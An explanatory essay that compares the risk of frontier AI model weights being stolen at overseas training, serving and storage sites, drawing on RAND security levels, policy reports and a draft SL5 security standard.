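# Training, serving or storing frontier AI models abroad: how each exposes the model weights

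## What a data center abroad holds, and when model weights are readable

An AI data center is a building or campus that houses specialised chips and the power and cooling equipment they need. Companies that develop frontier models (models at or near the highest capability available at the time) use these sites to train new models and to run finished ones for customers. Both take very large amounts of electricity. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), predicts that limits on energy and permits will push many of the new sites outside the West. Some of the largest projects of 2025 and 2026 are in the Gulf states.

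An AI developer that builds a data center abroad answers to two governments. Its home jurisdiction is the country whose law governs the developer, and the host state is the country where the data center stands. What the developer puts at risk in the host state depends far more on the work it does there than on the number of chips. It could use identical data centers to train its next model, answer questions with its current one, or store encrypted files that nobody on the site can open.

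### Weights and their size

A model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple nodes that pass numbers to one another. Each connection between two nodes has a strength, called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, explains that training adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on data centers and model weights, describes the resulting weights as "massive matrices". The weights and the software to run them together make up the model.

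Someone who has a model's weights needs little else to run it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, lists two other requirements. The first is chips, at an estimated cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The second is the architecture, the plan of the model's layers, which a thief might infer from the weights. By comparison, training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. Thiergart points out that a thief can also strip out the safety training that the developer added before release.

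Take a hypothetical model with one trillion weights, each stored in 2 bytes:

1,000,000,000,000 weights × 2 bytes = 2,000,000,000,000 bytes = 2 terabytes

Two terabytes is a realistic size for a model's weights. *fabric-lib* (2025), a paper on moving weights between machines, includes Kimi-K2, a model with a trillion parameters (another word for weights), and 2 bytes per weight is a common format for training. For serving, developers often round each weight to 1 byte, which halves the file to 1 terabyte. The 2-terabyte version alone fills the memory of 25 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Nobody can memorise such a file or read it out over the telephone. IAPS counts this as an advantage for the defender, since an engineer can memorise algorithms and ideas. But an ordinary portable drive can easily hold 2 terabytes.

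### One model from pretraining to retirement

At the start of pretraining, the first stage of training, the weights are random numbers and have no value. The developer then trains the model on billions or trillions of examples. This takes weeks or months and, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. The chips hold the weights in readable form throughout, because every training step reads and changes them. A cluster of that size typically contains many copies of the weights, each spread over a group of chips and processing different data. Some developers own the cluster, while others rent it from a specialised provider, whose technicians then work around the machines. Either way, the site holds the developer's newest model, though it performs poorly for the first weeks.

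Chips fail, and a run that lost its weights would have to start over, so the training software regularly saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints. Meta trained its Llama 3 405B model on about 16,000 chips for 54 days and had a failure roughly every three hours. *DataStates-LLM* (2026) uses this case to explain why saving has to be fast. *Checkmate* (2025) estimates that with a checkpoint every half hour, each failure in that run loses 4,096 chip-hours of work on average, and the 419 failures that Meta reported cost as much as $15 million in total. At that interval, a 54-day run writes about 2,600 checkpoints. The developer doesn't have to keep them all, but failures give it a reason to save more often, and in some kinds of later training the software saves after every step.

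Training runs also copy checkpoints to other systems. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps small, frequent saves in the memory of the same machine and neighbouring machines, and moves complete saves to remote storage. It reports tests on models of up to 40 billion parameters, a twenty-fifth of the trillion-weight example, so the system's speed at frontier scale is unproven. But the layout is a natural choice for any large run, and it puts a full copy of the model on a separate storage system, which may have its own administrators. A checkpoint meant for restarting a run also includes the training software's running records for each weight, so it takes up several times the space of the weights alone. A thief can skip those records and copy only the weights, which take up 2 terabytes in the trillion-weight example.

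Reinforcement learning follows pretraining. The model attempts tasks, such as math or programming problems, then a scoring system grades the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to the good ones. These attempts, called rollouts, are ordinary runs of the model. They can take more than 90% of the training time, according to *TensorHub* (2026), so developers often run them on separate chips. Each group of those chips holds a full copy of the current weights, and each training step makes every copy out of date. Engineers used *fabric-lib* to replace the weights of models with up to a trillion parameters in 1.3 seconds, sending them from 256 training chips, which used 2 bytes per weight, to 128 rollout chips, which used 1 byte per weight.

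The rollout chips don't have to be near the trainer. *RLBoost* (2025) describes running rollouts outside the training cluster, on cheap machines that the cloud provider can take back at any time. Each machine pulls a full copy of the latest weights over a slower connection when it joins. In another arrangement, which *WeightBridge* (2026) calls asynchronous, rollouts continue with slightly stale weights while the new ones arrive. For the trillion-weight model at 1 byte per weight, a link of 100 gigabits per second can send a full copy in 80 seconds. These papers focus on speed and cost, and none reports a test between continents. Still, they suggest that distance alone will not keep reinforcement learning on one site, so a foreign data center that only runs the model could hold weights newer than any customer has used.

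Once tests show that the model meets its specification, the developer chooses one checkpoint to release. If the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, securing particular copies no longer has any value, as RAND notes. A developer that keeps its weights closed sells access to the model instead. The customer sends text and gets text back but never receives the weights.

Running the finished model to answer those customers is called serving, or inference. According to *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on weight theft from serving machines, training tends to run on uniform, purpose-built clusters under fairly tight control, while serving is spread over rented chips, shared data centers and distant regions, and uses the same weights for millions of requests. Serving also multiplies the copies of the weights. If one working copy at 1 byte per weight takes 16 chips of 80 gigabytes, a site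 with 100,000 such chips has room for 6,250 complete copies.

Developers also run models for their own research. This research inference includes experiments, tests and the production of training material for the next model, including rollouts. The same machines may also serve customers. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own training, describes an inference system that handles automated evaluations, internal use, customer traffic and rollouts. "Inference only" is therefore a weak description of a foreign site, because a permit or contract in those words could cover a model that the public has used for a year or one that the developer has not announced.

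Internal use also creates stray copies. RAND anticipates that researchers may copy weights to a separate server to work with them, and asks developers either to block copies that break the security rules or to search for them regularly. Thiergart said in May 2025 that some weights were still on researchers' laptops.

When a developer retires a model, it stops offering the model and frees the chips. The weights in the stored checkpoint and any forgotten copies remain usable until somebody deletes them, and the model is as capable as it was at release. It loses value as newer models overtake it, but how fast depends on what a thief would want it for.

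### Stored, moving and in use

Security engineers sort data into three states: stored on a disk, moving over a network, and in use by a processor. Encryption easily protects stored data. It turns the 2-terabyte file into bits that look random to anyone without the key, which can be as short as 32 bytes (256 bits, the strength RAND calls for from the second of its five security levels upward). The owner then has to guard only the key, which can stay in another country. Burglars, or police with a warrant, could take every disk in the building and still be unable to read the data.

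Weights are also encrypted in transit and decrypted by the receiver, so a tap on the cable picks up only unreadable data. This is routine between sites but harder inside a cluster, where the encryption has to keep up with the enormous speed at which chips exchange data. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the highest of RAND's security levels, lists encrypted links between chips among the hardware features that developers will need.

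Encryption does not protect model weights during ordinary computation. To produce one token, the chips multiply numbers representing the user's text by the weights, layer after layer. If a weight is 0.5 and the input is 4, the result is 2. Encrypting the 0.5 turns it into a string of bits with no usable relation to 0.5, and multiplying that string by 4 gives nonsense. The machine therefore has to decrypt the weights first, and because the next token needs them again, they stay readable in the chips' memory for as long as the service runs. Homomorphic encryption allows calculation directly on encrypted numbers, but it is far too slow for models of this size.

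Thiergart and colleagues name four kinds of work that need direct access to the weights: training, inference, fine-tuning (further training on narrower material) and mechanistic interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings). A site that does any of them normally has readable weights somewhere. Confidential computing, which uses hardware features to keep the machine's owner and operator from accessing the data, can confine the readable weights to the inside of the chip. Even in the draft standard's design, the data is unencrypted in the chip's cores and memory while the chip computes.

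### Three kinds of site and five questions

Foreign sites fall into three kinds according to the work they do. Some host full training runs, some serve finished frontier weights to customers, and the rest hold only older or smaller models, or encrypted frontier weights without the key. *CloakLM* uses the phrase "different exposure profiles" for training and inference, but the term can apply to any site. A site's profile covers five things: which weights it holds, whether they are readable, how many copies it holds and for how long, how much data normally leaves, and who can touch the machines.

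| Question | Full training runs | Serving finished frontier weights | Only lesser or encrypted models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which weights? | The next model at every stage, with its checkpoints | The current model; unreleased ones too, if rollouts run there | Older or smaller models, or frontier weights as encrypted files |
| Readable? | Yes, throughout the run | Yes, whenever the service runs | Lesser models yes, encrypted files no |
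| How many copies, for how long? | Many in chip memory, plus checkpoints in storage; weeks or months | One per working copy of the model, possibly thousands; as long as the model is on offer | Any number, for any time |
| How much data normally leaves? | Little from day to day, then whole checkpoints | A steady stream of short answers | Answers from lesser models; from storage, encrypted files when the developer recalls them |
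| Who can touch the machines? | The operator's technicians and guards, the developer's engineers, the host state | The same people, plus landlords and neighbours at shared sites | The same people, with less to take |

A campus can fit more than one column of the table. The same chips can serve customers by day and run rollouts at night, in which case the site has the more exposed answer on every row. The table also covers only weights. A training site needs training code and data too, and RAND regards the architecture as harder to protect than the weights because it is much smaller.

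Training and serving sites differ in their outgoing traffic more than the table shows. A long answer to a customer is perhaps 4 kilobytes of text, so the 2-terabyte file is as large as 500 million such answers. A serving site receives the weights once and has no business reason to send them out again, so it is at least conceivable to cap its outgoing data far below what copying the weights would require. A training site has to send out the weights at least once if other sites are to serve the model, and after every update if rollouts run elsewhere, so large outgoing transfers of weights are part of its normal work.

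Some experts whom RAND interviewed insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the developer cuts the number of its staff with authorised access to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. At any site, electricians and repair crews also need physical access to the chips, even without authorised access to the weights. Abroad, many of these workers live under the host state's law.

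### RAND's five security levels

Much of the debate over foreign sites uses a scale from the same report. RAND interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 ways of stealing weights, and defined five security levels according to which attackers a system could probably stop. Security Level 1 (SL1) stops amateurs, and SL2 stops most opportunistic attacks by professionals. SL3 stops criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders. SL4 stops most standard operations by the leading state hacking groups, and SL5 could plausibly stop most of the top-priority operations of the most capable states. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible". A year later Thiergart informally estimated that most frontier developers were between SL2 and SL3. The task force behind the 2026 draft standard wants frontier developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

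Most of RAND's analysis of state attackers assumes that a foreign government is trying to steal the weights secretly from outside the country where they are held. This assumption behind the scale matters a lot for sites abroad, because RAND warns that protecting weights is much harder where the local intelligence services have a history of using state power for cyber or physical operations on their own soil. The host state can license the data center's operator, vet its guards and send in the police, and RAND's list of attack methods includes armed break-ins and military takeover. A developer could therefore build an exact copy abroad of a building that met SL4 at home and still face a stronger attacker there.

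## The case for training at home and serving abroad

A developer that cannot get enough electricity at home has to do some of its work abroad, within a host state's reach. Yusuf Mahmood, a research fellow at RAND, told the AI policy publication Transformer that he expects it to be "significantly harder to adequately secure model weights" abroad. One response is to send abroad only the work that would do the least damage if a thief got into the site. Developers would train their models at home or in closely allied countries and use foreign data centers to run finished models for customers.

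Customers get faster answers from a data center near them, while training depends far less on location, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). A developer can therefore choose its training site for security and lose little. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, estimate that a major data center takes about 22 months from approval to first operation in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), before any delay from the war in Iran, and 24 months in the United States. These are rough medians, and a site big enough for frontier training may take longer to get power. But a two-month difference is a weak reason to move a training run to the Gulf.

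### What else a thief would find at a training site

A serving site needs the weights, the architecture and the software that runs them. A training site also holds the training code, the data, records of what the engineers tried, and a series of unfinished models. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) warns that physical access to data centers in the UAE and Saudi Arabia would make it easier for the host state to steal training data and algorithmic insights as well as weights.

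The methods may be worth more than any one model, because they help a thief to produce the next one. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, cites an estimate that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability halves about every eight months. At that rate, a rival whose methods are a year out of date needs this many times more computing power to match the leader:

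2^(12 ÷ 8) ≈ 2.8

Stealing the current methods would close that gap without any more chips, which matters most to a rival that is short of them, such as China. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put China's 2025 output of AI chips at 1–4 percent of American production. A thief who takes only a finished model can run it and train it further, but can learn little from the weights about how the developer made them.

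Methods also leak through people, wherever the data center is. Egan reports that many people believe the Chinese company DeepSeek used OpenAI's know-how to build its R1 model. DeepSeek might have trained R1 on the answers of OpenAI's o1 model, a technique called distillation, or its engineers might have picked up ideas in conversation at Silicon Valley parties. Training at home prevents neither, but it does keep the complete code, data and records away from the host state, and those are far more useful than what someone remembers from a conversation.

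If a thief steals an unfinished model before anyone has tested it, its developer may not know what the thief can now do. Egan warns that frontier training runs could produce unexpected and dangerous capabilities, including some with military uses, and wants only trusted allies to handle such discoveries. A checkpoint from the middle of training may also have none of the safety training that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests, but this is a smaller problem, since a thief can strip the safety training out of a released model too.

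An unreleased model is also a better target because stealing it saves a rival more time. According to Egan, DeepSeek released R1 a little more than four months after OpenAI released o1, and the two performed about equally well. If a rival can always match a released model in four months, stealing the model on the day of its release saves four months, and stealing it three months earlier saves seven. The four-month figure rests on a single case, and DeepSeek may have had help from o1's answers.

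Training is also harder to guard than serving. Engineers need access to the weights, the data and the logs to find out why a run has failed or why the model has stopped improving. A serving site runs a fixed file, and most of its engineers can restart the model without opening that file. A training site also regularly sends out whole checkpoints, so a thief's 2-terabyte transfer could pass for one of them, whereas the same transfer from a serving site should set off an alarm.

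### Egan's plan, country by country

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, published Egan's report in July 2025, two months after the Trump administration announced AI partnerships with the UAE and Saudi Arabia. The Emirati agreement includes a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi and, reportedly, imports of 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. A fifth of the chips would reportedly go to G42, the UAE's leading AI company, and the rest to American companies building there.

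Egan supports these partnerships, with conditions. She wants the United States and its closest allies to control the largest AI clusters in the world and to keep frontier training there. American companies would supply everyone else with what she calls "subfrontier" compute, meaning computing power below the level of the leading clusters. She picks six partners:

| Partners | Why Egan picks them | What she would have them host |
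|---|---|---|
| Australia and the United Kingdom | The closest allies, who already share defence technology with the United States | Joint frontier projects |
| UAE and Saudi Arabia | Cheap energy, money and rulers who can override permit rules, so they could overtake American compute | Large data centers with safeguards, kept below the American lead |
| India and Brazil | Large emerging economies that could move closer to China | Compute below the frontier, under agreements written for each country |

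For the most advanced training runs, Egan says, the United States should rely only on Australia and the United Kingdom. Her model for an Australian site is Pine Gap, a top-secret facility in the outback that the United States and Australia set up by treaty in 1966 and still staff together. An AI site like it would be remote and follow American security standards. The United Kingdom would mainly contribute researchers, its AI Security Institute and its signals intelligence agency, since power there is expensive and permits are slow. Egan used to work in the Australian prime minister's department, so she knows this alliance firsthand and may also be inclined to favour it.

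The advantage of this part of the plan is that Australia and the United Kingdom are trusted allies, but building there would be slow. Phillips-Robins and colleagues found no major publicly known cluster of AI chips operating in Australia as of June 2026. They estimate that a typical project takes 34 months in the United Kingdom, ten months longer than in the United States. A developer short of power today would get little help from either ally for some years.

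Egan asks for three kinds of safeguard in the UAE:

- Strong cybersecurity and physical security, to protect the AI developers' intellectual property in the data centers.
- Checks on who rents the chips through the cloud, known as know-your-customer rules.
- Technical and other measures to stop anyone from diverting chips and equipment to China.

She suggests starting from the security requirements in the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a Biden administration export rule that the Trump administration rescinded in May 2025. She also wants research on chips whose location can be verified. For Saudi Arabia, she leaves the amount of compute and the safeguards to further negotiation. She worries most that China will get access to advanced AI through the kingdom, where Huawei is the main supplier of 5G equipment.

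Only the first safeguard protects weights, while the other two protect chips and computing time. This fits Egan's larger fear that the UAE could build enough compute to overtake the United States and stop needing it as a partner. She is also skeptical of the UAE's separation from China. G42 gave up its Chinese investments to win a deal with Microsoft, but they reportedly went to another fund overseen by G42's chairman, the UAE's national security adviser.

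The Gulf states have few alternatives to American chips for now, which weakens the objection that strict conditions would drive them to Chinese suppliers. Egan argues that China cannot meet its own demand for AI chips, let alone the Gulf's, and cites analysts who put its hardware at least four years behind. Phillips-Robins and colleagues, writing later, expect China to make only 1–2 percent as many AI chips as the United States in 2026. Egan still wants Washington to monitor China's progress and revise its rules if the situation changes.

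Limiting the size of a cluster does not limit which model it can run. As few as 16 chips can hold the trillion-weight model, so even a very small "subfrontier" site could run the newest frontier model. A size limit stops the host from training a rival model at that scale, but protecting American weights requires a separate rule on which models may go there, and Egan's recommendations don't include one.

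### Sites that are slow to replace

Brookings published its paper in August 2026 as the start of nine months of research, with funding from Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm. The paper does not yet propose a framework. Its main claim is that governments should decide which frontier AI work may go to which country, and under what conditions, instead of whether the infrastructure may go abroad at all. Those decisions would depend on the kind of computing, the host's laws and loyalties, and who owns and operates the site.

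The paper also gives a reason for training at home that is unrelated to theft. If large parts of the American AI industry come to rely on sites abroad, the host states could use that reliance as leverage in a diplomatic dispute. Brookings compares this with the concentration of advanced chipmaking in Taiwan, but grants that AI data centers are unlikely to become that concentrated. The risk is greatest for training clusters, which are expensive and slow to rebuild. The United States might have to take on new military commitments to defend them.

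If a developer loses access to a foreign site that served customers, it can send their questions to other data centers with spare chips, though some customers will get slower answers. If the site was training the next model, the developer needs tens of thousands of closely linked chips somewhere else. A checkpoint stored at home saves the work done so far, but building a replacement cluster from scratch in the United States takes about two years.

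Attackers other than the host government can also cause the loss. Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data center facilities in the Middle East on 1 March 2026, and Brookings doubts that air defences and reinforced buildings can reliably stop long attacks by cheap drones.

But keeping training at home does not remove the host country's leverage. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare a bloc of countries that hosts AI data centers to OPEC. They argue that even a single-digit percentage of the world's supply of AI computing would probably be enough to cause real harm if the bloc could credibly take it offline. They make no exception for sites that only serve customers. A developer with most of its serving capacity in one foreign country would be short of chips if the host cut the power, and might have to take chips from training to keep its customers. A developer's dependence on a host is therefore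 determined by the share of its computing there as well as the type of work.

The host state also depends on the foreign company. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that a state does not automatically control the models a foreign company trains on its soil, and that a model on a local site falls behind unless the provider keeps updating it. A government that seized a serving site would have a working model, but it would start to become outdated immediately. It could also get the code and data to continue the work if it seized a training site, though it would still need skilled engineers and a supply of chips.

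### Reinforcement learning on the wrong side of the line

So far, the plan treats training and running a model as separate activities. Reinforcement learning combines them, because it consists largely of running the model to produce rollouts. A developer can do this far from the chips that update the weights.

Suppose a developer updates its next model in Texas and uses 50,000 chips in Abu Dhabi to generate the rollouts. At 16 chips per copy, the Abu Dhabi site holds 3,125 copies of an unreleased model, and newer versions replace them as training continues. Every chip there is running inference, so a ban on training abroad might not cover the site.

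Such a site would lose much of the safety that the plan is meant to provide. It has the newest weights and normally the training tasks, which are part of the developer's methods. A rival who copied enough of the rollouts could also use them for distillation without stealing the weights. Because the site sends rollouts back to Texas as text all day, a limit on outgoing data would not easily stop the theft.

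Besides rollouts, research inference includes experiments and synthetic data (training material that a model writes). Egan points to these uses to argue that more computing power leads to better models, which then speed up further research. But this internal use undermines any simple rule about where training may happen, because much of the work that produces the next model doesn't look like training.

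Brookings avoids the problem by counting "inference for research" as part of developing frontier models, along with training. All development work then stays at home, including training runs, rollouts, internal tests and synthetic data generation, while foreign sites serve customers. Dividing the work this way protects the weights much better, although it is still the wrong choice in some cases.

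A rule meant to protect weights should name the models that a foreign site may hold, whatever the site uses them for. A developer might use a foreign site to write practice problems for training its next model, with a model that the public has used for a year. This is development work, but it puts no new weights abroad. If the developer instead let a few large customers try an unreleased model from the site, it would be serving customers, yet its newest weights would be abroad. A rule that allowed only models already on general release would permit the practice problems and forbid the early trial. The purpose of the work still matters for the other risks, since the practice problems would reveal something of the developer's methods, and a host could delay the next model by cutting off access to them.

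### Whether an outsider could check

A home government inspector or independent auditor would find a rule about purpose very hard to enforce. A chip does the same multiplications whether a math problem comes from a student or a training program, and one inference system can handle both. Egan's know-your-customer rules would not help, because they identify who rents the chips, and here the user is the developer.

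Incoming traffic can help an inspector tell a rollout site from a serving site. A serving site needs a new copy of the weights only when the developer releases a model, perhaps a few times a year, while a rollout site needs one every time the developer updates the model. If the trillion-weight model arrives every ten minutes at 1 byte per weight, the site receives 144 terabytes a day, as much as 36 billion customer questions of 4 kilobytes each. An inspector could see that volume without decrypting anything. But the developer could shrink the traffic by sending only the changes, or a busy site could hide it among its customers' videos and documents. The inspector would also miss an unreleased model that the developer uses for tests or synthetic data, since it can arrive once and stay the same for months, like any released model.

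A more direct check would identify the weights themselves. Software can compute a short fingerprint of any file, and a fingerprint of the weights on the chips would show whether they match a released model. A proposal in War on the Rocks for standard deals with Gulf partners would tie weights to secure enclaves (protected areas of the hardware) and track both chips and workloads. If the enclaves also signed a fingerprint of the weights they load, an inspector could check it against a list of permitted models without seeing the weights. This would enforce a rule about which models may run, but not about what they are used for. It would also have to cover every chip on the site, because 16 unmonitored chips are enough for one copy.

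Public commitments by developers would give inspectors something to check. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, holds that democracies must lead in both developing and deploying AI, but this principle is about countries and can't be used to decide what a particular data center may run. OpenAI's Stargate project includes a data center in the UAE, and the US government approved advanced chips for a Microsoft-run facility there in December 2024, but neither building plans nor export approvals show which models will run on the chips. A developer could make a commitment testable by promising that a site will load only models on general release, and by publishing those models' fingerprints.

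Even a perfectly enforced rule of this kind would leave finished frontier weights abroad. The Carnegie Endowment's 2024 paper describes a stricter strategy, in which the United States and its trusted partners keep physical control of the means to both develop and deploy the most advanced systems. India, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and the UAE would fall outside the trusted group. A supporter of that strategy would object that training at home protects only the next model, because the current model's weights remain at every foreign site that serves it.

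## The case that serving sites expose the most valuable weights

The opposing view is that developers should be least willing to send the finished model abroad. Customers pay for that model, the developer has tested it, and a thief can use it the same day. The developer also copies it to many machines in many places, often machines it doesn't own, and leaves it there unchanged for months. On this view, a serving site in the Gulf is at least as worrying as a training run there.

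Kunal Jain and two colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology make the most direct version of this argument in *CloakLM*. They write that during training, the weights are short-lived, keep changing and stay on a few closely managed clusters. Once the model goes into service, fixed copies sit for long periods on other companies' hardware. But their paper is about protecting serving machines, and they leave training to later work. They took no measurements at a training cluster, so the contrast is an untested assumption.

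### Where the weights lie during serving

When a service starts, each server copies the weights from storage into the memory attached to its AI chips. The weights stay there unchanged, so a server that loads a model in January may still hold the same weights in June.

At a rented site, the developer controls the software on its own servers but not the building, the cables between machines or the other computers on the same network, and it has no good way to check who can reach them. *CloakLM* emphasises that the weights don't change during serving. An intruder who gets only part of the file one day can therefore come back for the rest. During training, pieces taken on different days would come from different versions of the model.

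According to the same paper, most serving today also runs without confidential computing, because that protection slows the model's answers. The paper's own defence, which scatters the weights around the chip's memory, has been tested only on models of up to 30 billion parameters.

### How many copies a site holds

The Russian trade outlet ServerNews reports in *Firmus развернёт для OpenAI ИИ ЦОД в Малайзии* that OpenAI will be the main customer of two data centers that the Australian company Firmus plans in Malaysia. OpenAI expects the sites to help it meet demand for its products in the region and worldwide, so serving is probably a large part of their work. Firmus plans to fill its unfinished sites with Nvidia racks (cabinets of linked servers) that hold 72 chips each.

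Suppose a site has 100,000 chips in racks of that size:

100,000 chips ÷ 72 chips per rack ≈ 1,389 racks

Even with 80 gigabytes of memory per chip, a rack would have 5.76 terabytes, enough for the 2-terabyte model and the customers' conversations. If each rack holds one copy, the site has about 1,400 readable copies. The developer could fit several times as many by rounding the weights and using fewer chips for each copy.

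A thief needs only one of them, but more copies do give more chances. Suppose that somebody has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of getting the weights out of any particular rack, and that the racks are independent of one another. The chance of losing the weights from at least one of the 1,389 racks is then:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^1,389 ≈ 0.13

That is 13% a year, compared with 0.01% for a single rack. The 1-in-10,000 figure is invented, and the calculation assumes that each rack is compromised independently, which is reasonable for only some threats, such as a bribed technician who opens one cabinet. A flaw in software that every rack runs, or a host government that took over the building, would expose all the copies together, so a site with one copy is no safer against these threats than a site with 1,400. The host state is the attacker that a developer doesn't face at home, so the number of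 copies is a poor measure of the extra danger of going abroad.

A training cluster isn't much better in this respect. Training needs more memory per weight, but even if each copy fills four racks, the same 100,000 chips hold about 350 copies. The last checkpoint of the whole training process is normally the finished model, so for at least the final days, the training site holds the same weights that the serving sites will receive.

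### Time, places, owners and connections

The weights of a finished model stay at serving sites much longer than at the site that trained it. Suppose a model is worth stealing only in the last two weeks of its training, at one site, and the developer then serves it for a year from ten sites:

- Training: 14 days × 1 site = 14 site-days
- Serving: 365 days × 10 sites = 3,650 site-days

On these numbers, a training site would have to be about 260 times as likely as a serving site to lose the weights on any given day for the two dangers to be equal. Training is harder to guard from day to day, but a difference that large seems unlikely.

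This calculation understates the exposure from training, though. When a run ends, the developer usually starts the next one on the same chips, and old checkpoints may stay in storage. An intruder with lasting access could take each new model as it appeared. The training site then has something worth stealing on all 365 days, and the ratio falls from 260 to 10, the number of serving sites.

Replacing weights often also gives little protection against a quick theft, since a fast connection can carry the whole file in a few minutes. Serving sites keep the file fixed, which mainly helps a thief who has to work slowly. If getting the weights out unnoticed takes three weeks, the file at a serving site will stay the same throughout, so all the stolen pieces will come from the same version.

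Much of the argument depends on the number of sites. A developer has few sites big enough for a frontier training run, but it can serve a model from many, because a single rack can run the whole model. Brookings collects three views on how fast serving is growing. The International Energy Agency wrote in 2026 that AI's energy use had already shifted decisively from training to inference. McKinsey expected inference to overtake training in 2027, while the research group Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute found the trend unclear. If either of the first two views is right, developers will probably want more serving sites, including more abroad.

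The largest Gulf project may also be spread across more sites than planned. Six people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the UAE was revising its plans for a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi after the Iranian attacks (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*). Four of them said it would now likely become a network of data centers across the country. G42 said that work was progressing as planned and that the details were under continuous review.

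Spreading the chips across buildings makes sense against drones, since one strike can't disable everything. It does less to protect the weights, because the number of copies depends on the number of chips and stays about the same, while each building needs its own guards, repair crews and outside connection. It isn't certain what work these buildings will do, but Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has described what sounds like serving. He has said that the first one-gigawatt phase will have enough capacity to connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models.

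Ownership is a weaker point for the opposing view. Developers often serve models abroad from sites they don't own. Firmus will supply the capacity in Malaysia, and the Emirati project is led by G42, which the UAE's national security adviser controls, so the site's owner may be hard to distinguish from the host state. But developers rent training clusters too, and a developer with enough money could serve customers from a building that it owns and staffs itself. A developer worried about G42's access can negotiate over who operates the machines without changing what the machines are used for.

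Serving is easier to protect in one respect, because it can work through a very slow outside connection. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe groups of 128 chips with fast links to each other and a very slow link to everything else. Such a group could still answer questions in text, but it couldn't efficiently join a training run that used chips elsewhere. They propose this design so that one country can check that another isn't secretly training a large model, and they think it would need only minor changes to existing technology. The slow link would also delay anyone trying to copy 2 terabytes of weights, but ordinary serving sites have fast connections, so a developer would have to install it.

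Brookings, by contrast, considers the risks abroad especially serious at sites that develop frontier models, citing how much value a single facility holds. It makes this judgement in an introductory paper, before the research meant to rank the risks. The judgement is also compatible with much of what *CloakLM* claims. A developer might lose a finished model more easily from one of its ten serving sites and still lose far more in a single theft from the training site.

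The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no documented case of weight theft from any kind of site as of December 2025, so there are no known thefts to show whether serving sites expose the most valuable weights. The lack of documented cases is mildly reassuring, but a successful spy would not announce a theft, and the developer might not know about it.

### Strangers in the same building

A developer that serves customers abroad may also share a building with a competitor. In *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* (Lawfare), Shah and Feldman (2026) argue that American companies are renting space next to Chinese ones and that hardly anyone is paying attention. Shah is a former national security official at the US Department of Commerce, and Feldman worked as an AI engineer for the federal government.

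They are concerned about colocation, in which several companies lease racks in one facility and share its power, cooling and network connections. By their figures, colocation accounts for more than 90% of public data centers worldwide and about a fifth of global computing capacity. Tenants rely on locked racks, cameras and access records to protect their servers from one another. But companies frequently replace servers, often using local contractors on short terms. A contractor who is in the building every week for legitimate work has many chances to tamper with equipment.

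Shah and Feldman think this is much easier overseas, where American regulators have no jurisdiction. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent are spending billions on data centers in Southeast Asia, and American firms want space in the same markets. Vacancies there have been close to zero for three years, so tenants accept whatever space is available, and landlords rarely advertise who their other tenants are.

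Their example is an American company that trains its most advanced models one rack away from a Chinese tenant subject to Beijing's intelligence laws. This is an odd example because a frontier training run fills entire buildings, leaving little room for other tenants. Their argument applies better to serving. A developer that wants fast answers for customers in Singapore could lease a few racks in a shared hall there, each of which could hold the complete model.

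The danger from other tenants shrinks as the site grows. *CloakLM* notes that large-scale serving usually doesn't share servers, because the models are too big to leave room for another tenant. Another tenant would then be in the next rack or on the same network, which is still close but harder to exploit. A developer that leases the whole building has no neighbours. OpenAI will be the anchor customer of both Malaysian sites, which usually means the biggest tenant and sometimes the only one.

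Shah and Feldman name no case in which a neighbouring tenant stole a model. At a minimum, they advise companies with frontier systems to know who else is in the building. A January 2025 rule would have gone further by requiring developers to keep weights on separate servers from other companies' data, but it has effectively been abandoned. A developer can still put the same terms in its lease if it has enough bargaining power in a market with almost no vacant space. Neither those terms nor sole use of the building would keep out the host state.

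### The same walls for training and serving

The debate so far assumes that a developer sells its best model, but a developer close to automating its own AI research might keep that model to itself for months. Thiergart and colleagues consider such a developer in the 2026 draft standard for SL5. They argue that, at that point, a frontier model is worth more for the research it does inside the company than for the answers it gives to customers. The developer's serving sites would then hold the second-best weights, and the most valuable ones would be wherever the internal work runs.

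Lisa Thiergart and five co-authors wrote the draft, version 0.1, for the SL5 Task Force, which began work in March 2025. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes the task force as a project inside an American non-profit, with participants from AI developers, data center operators, chip suppliers and national security. The draft's acknowledgements include the head of security at OpenAI and a deputy head of security at Anthropic, although being listed doesn't imply agreement with the draft.

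The draft assumes an extremely strong attacker. Its operation is comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of anything public, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion and access that a state has built up over decades. Few developers would pay to protect every model they own against such an attacker, so the draft applies only to "covered models", which are frontier models that pass a capability threshold each developer sets for itself.

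A covered model may run only in a Weight Enclave, a small, isolated part of the developer's network. All work that needs direct access to the weights, from training and serving to interpretability, takes place in these enclaves under the same rules:

- The chips run only software that the developer has tested and signed, and nobody may write and run code there interactively.
- Each enclave stays within one building and has a physical limit on how much data can leave.
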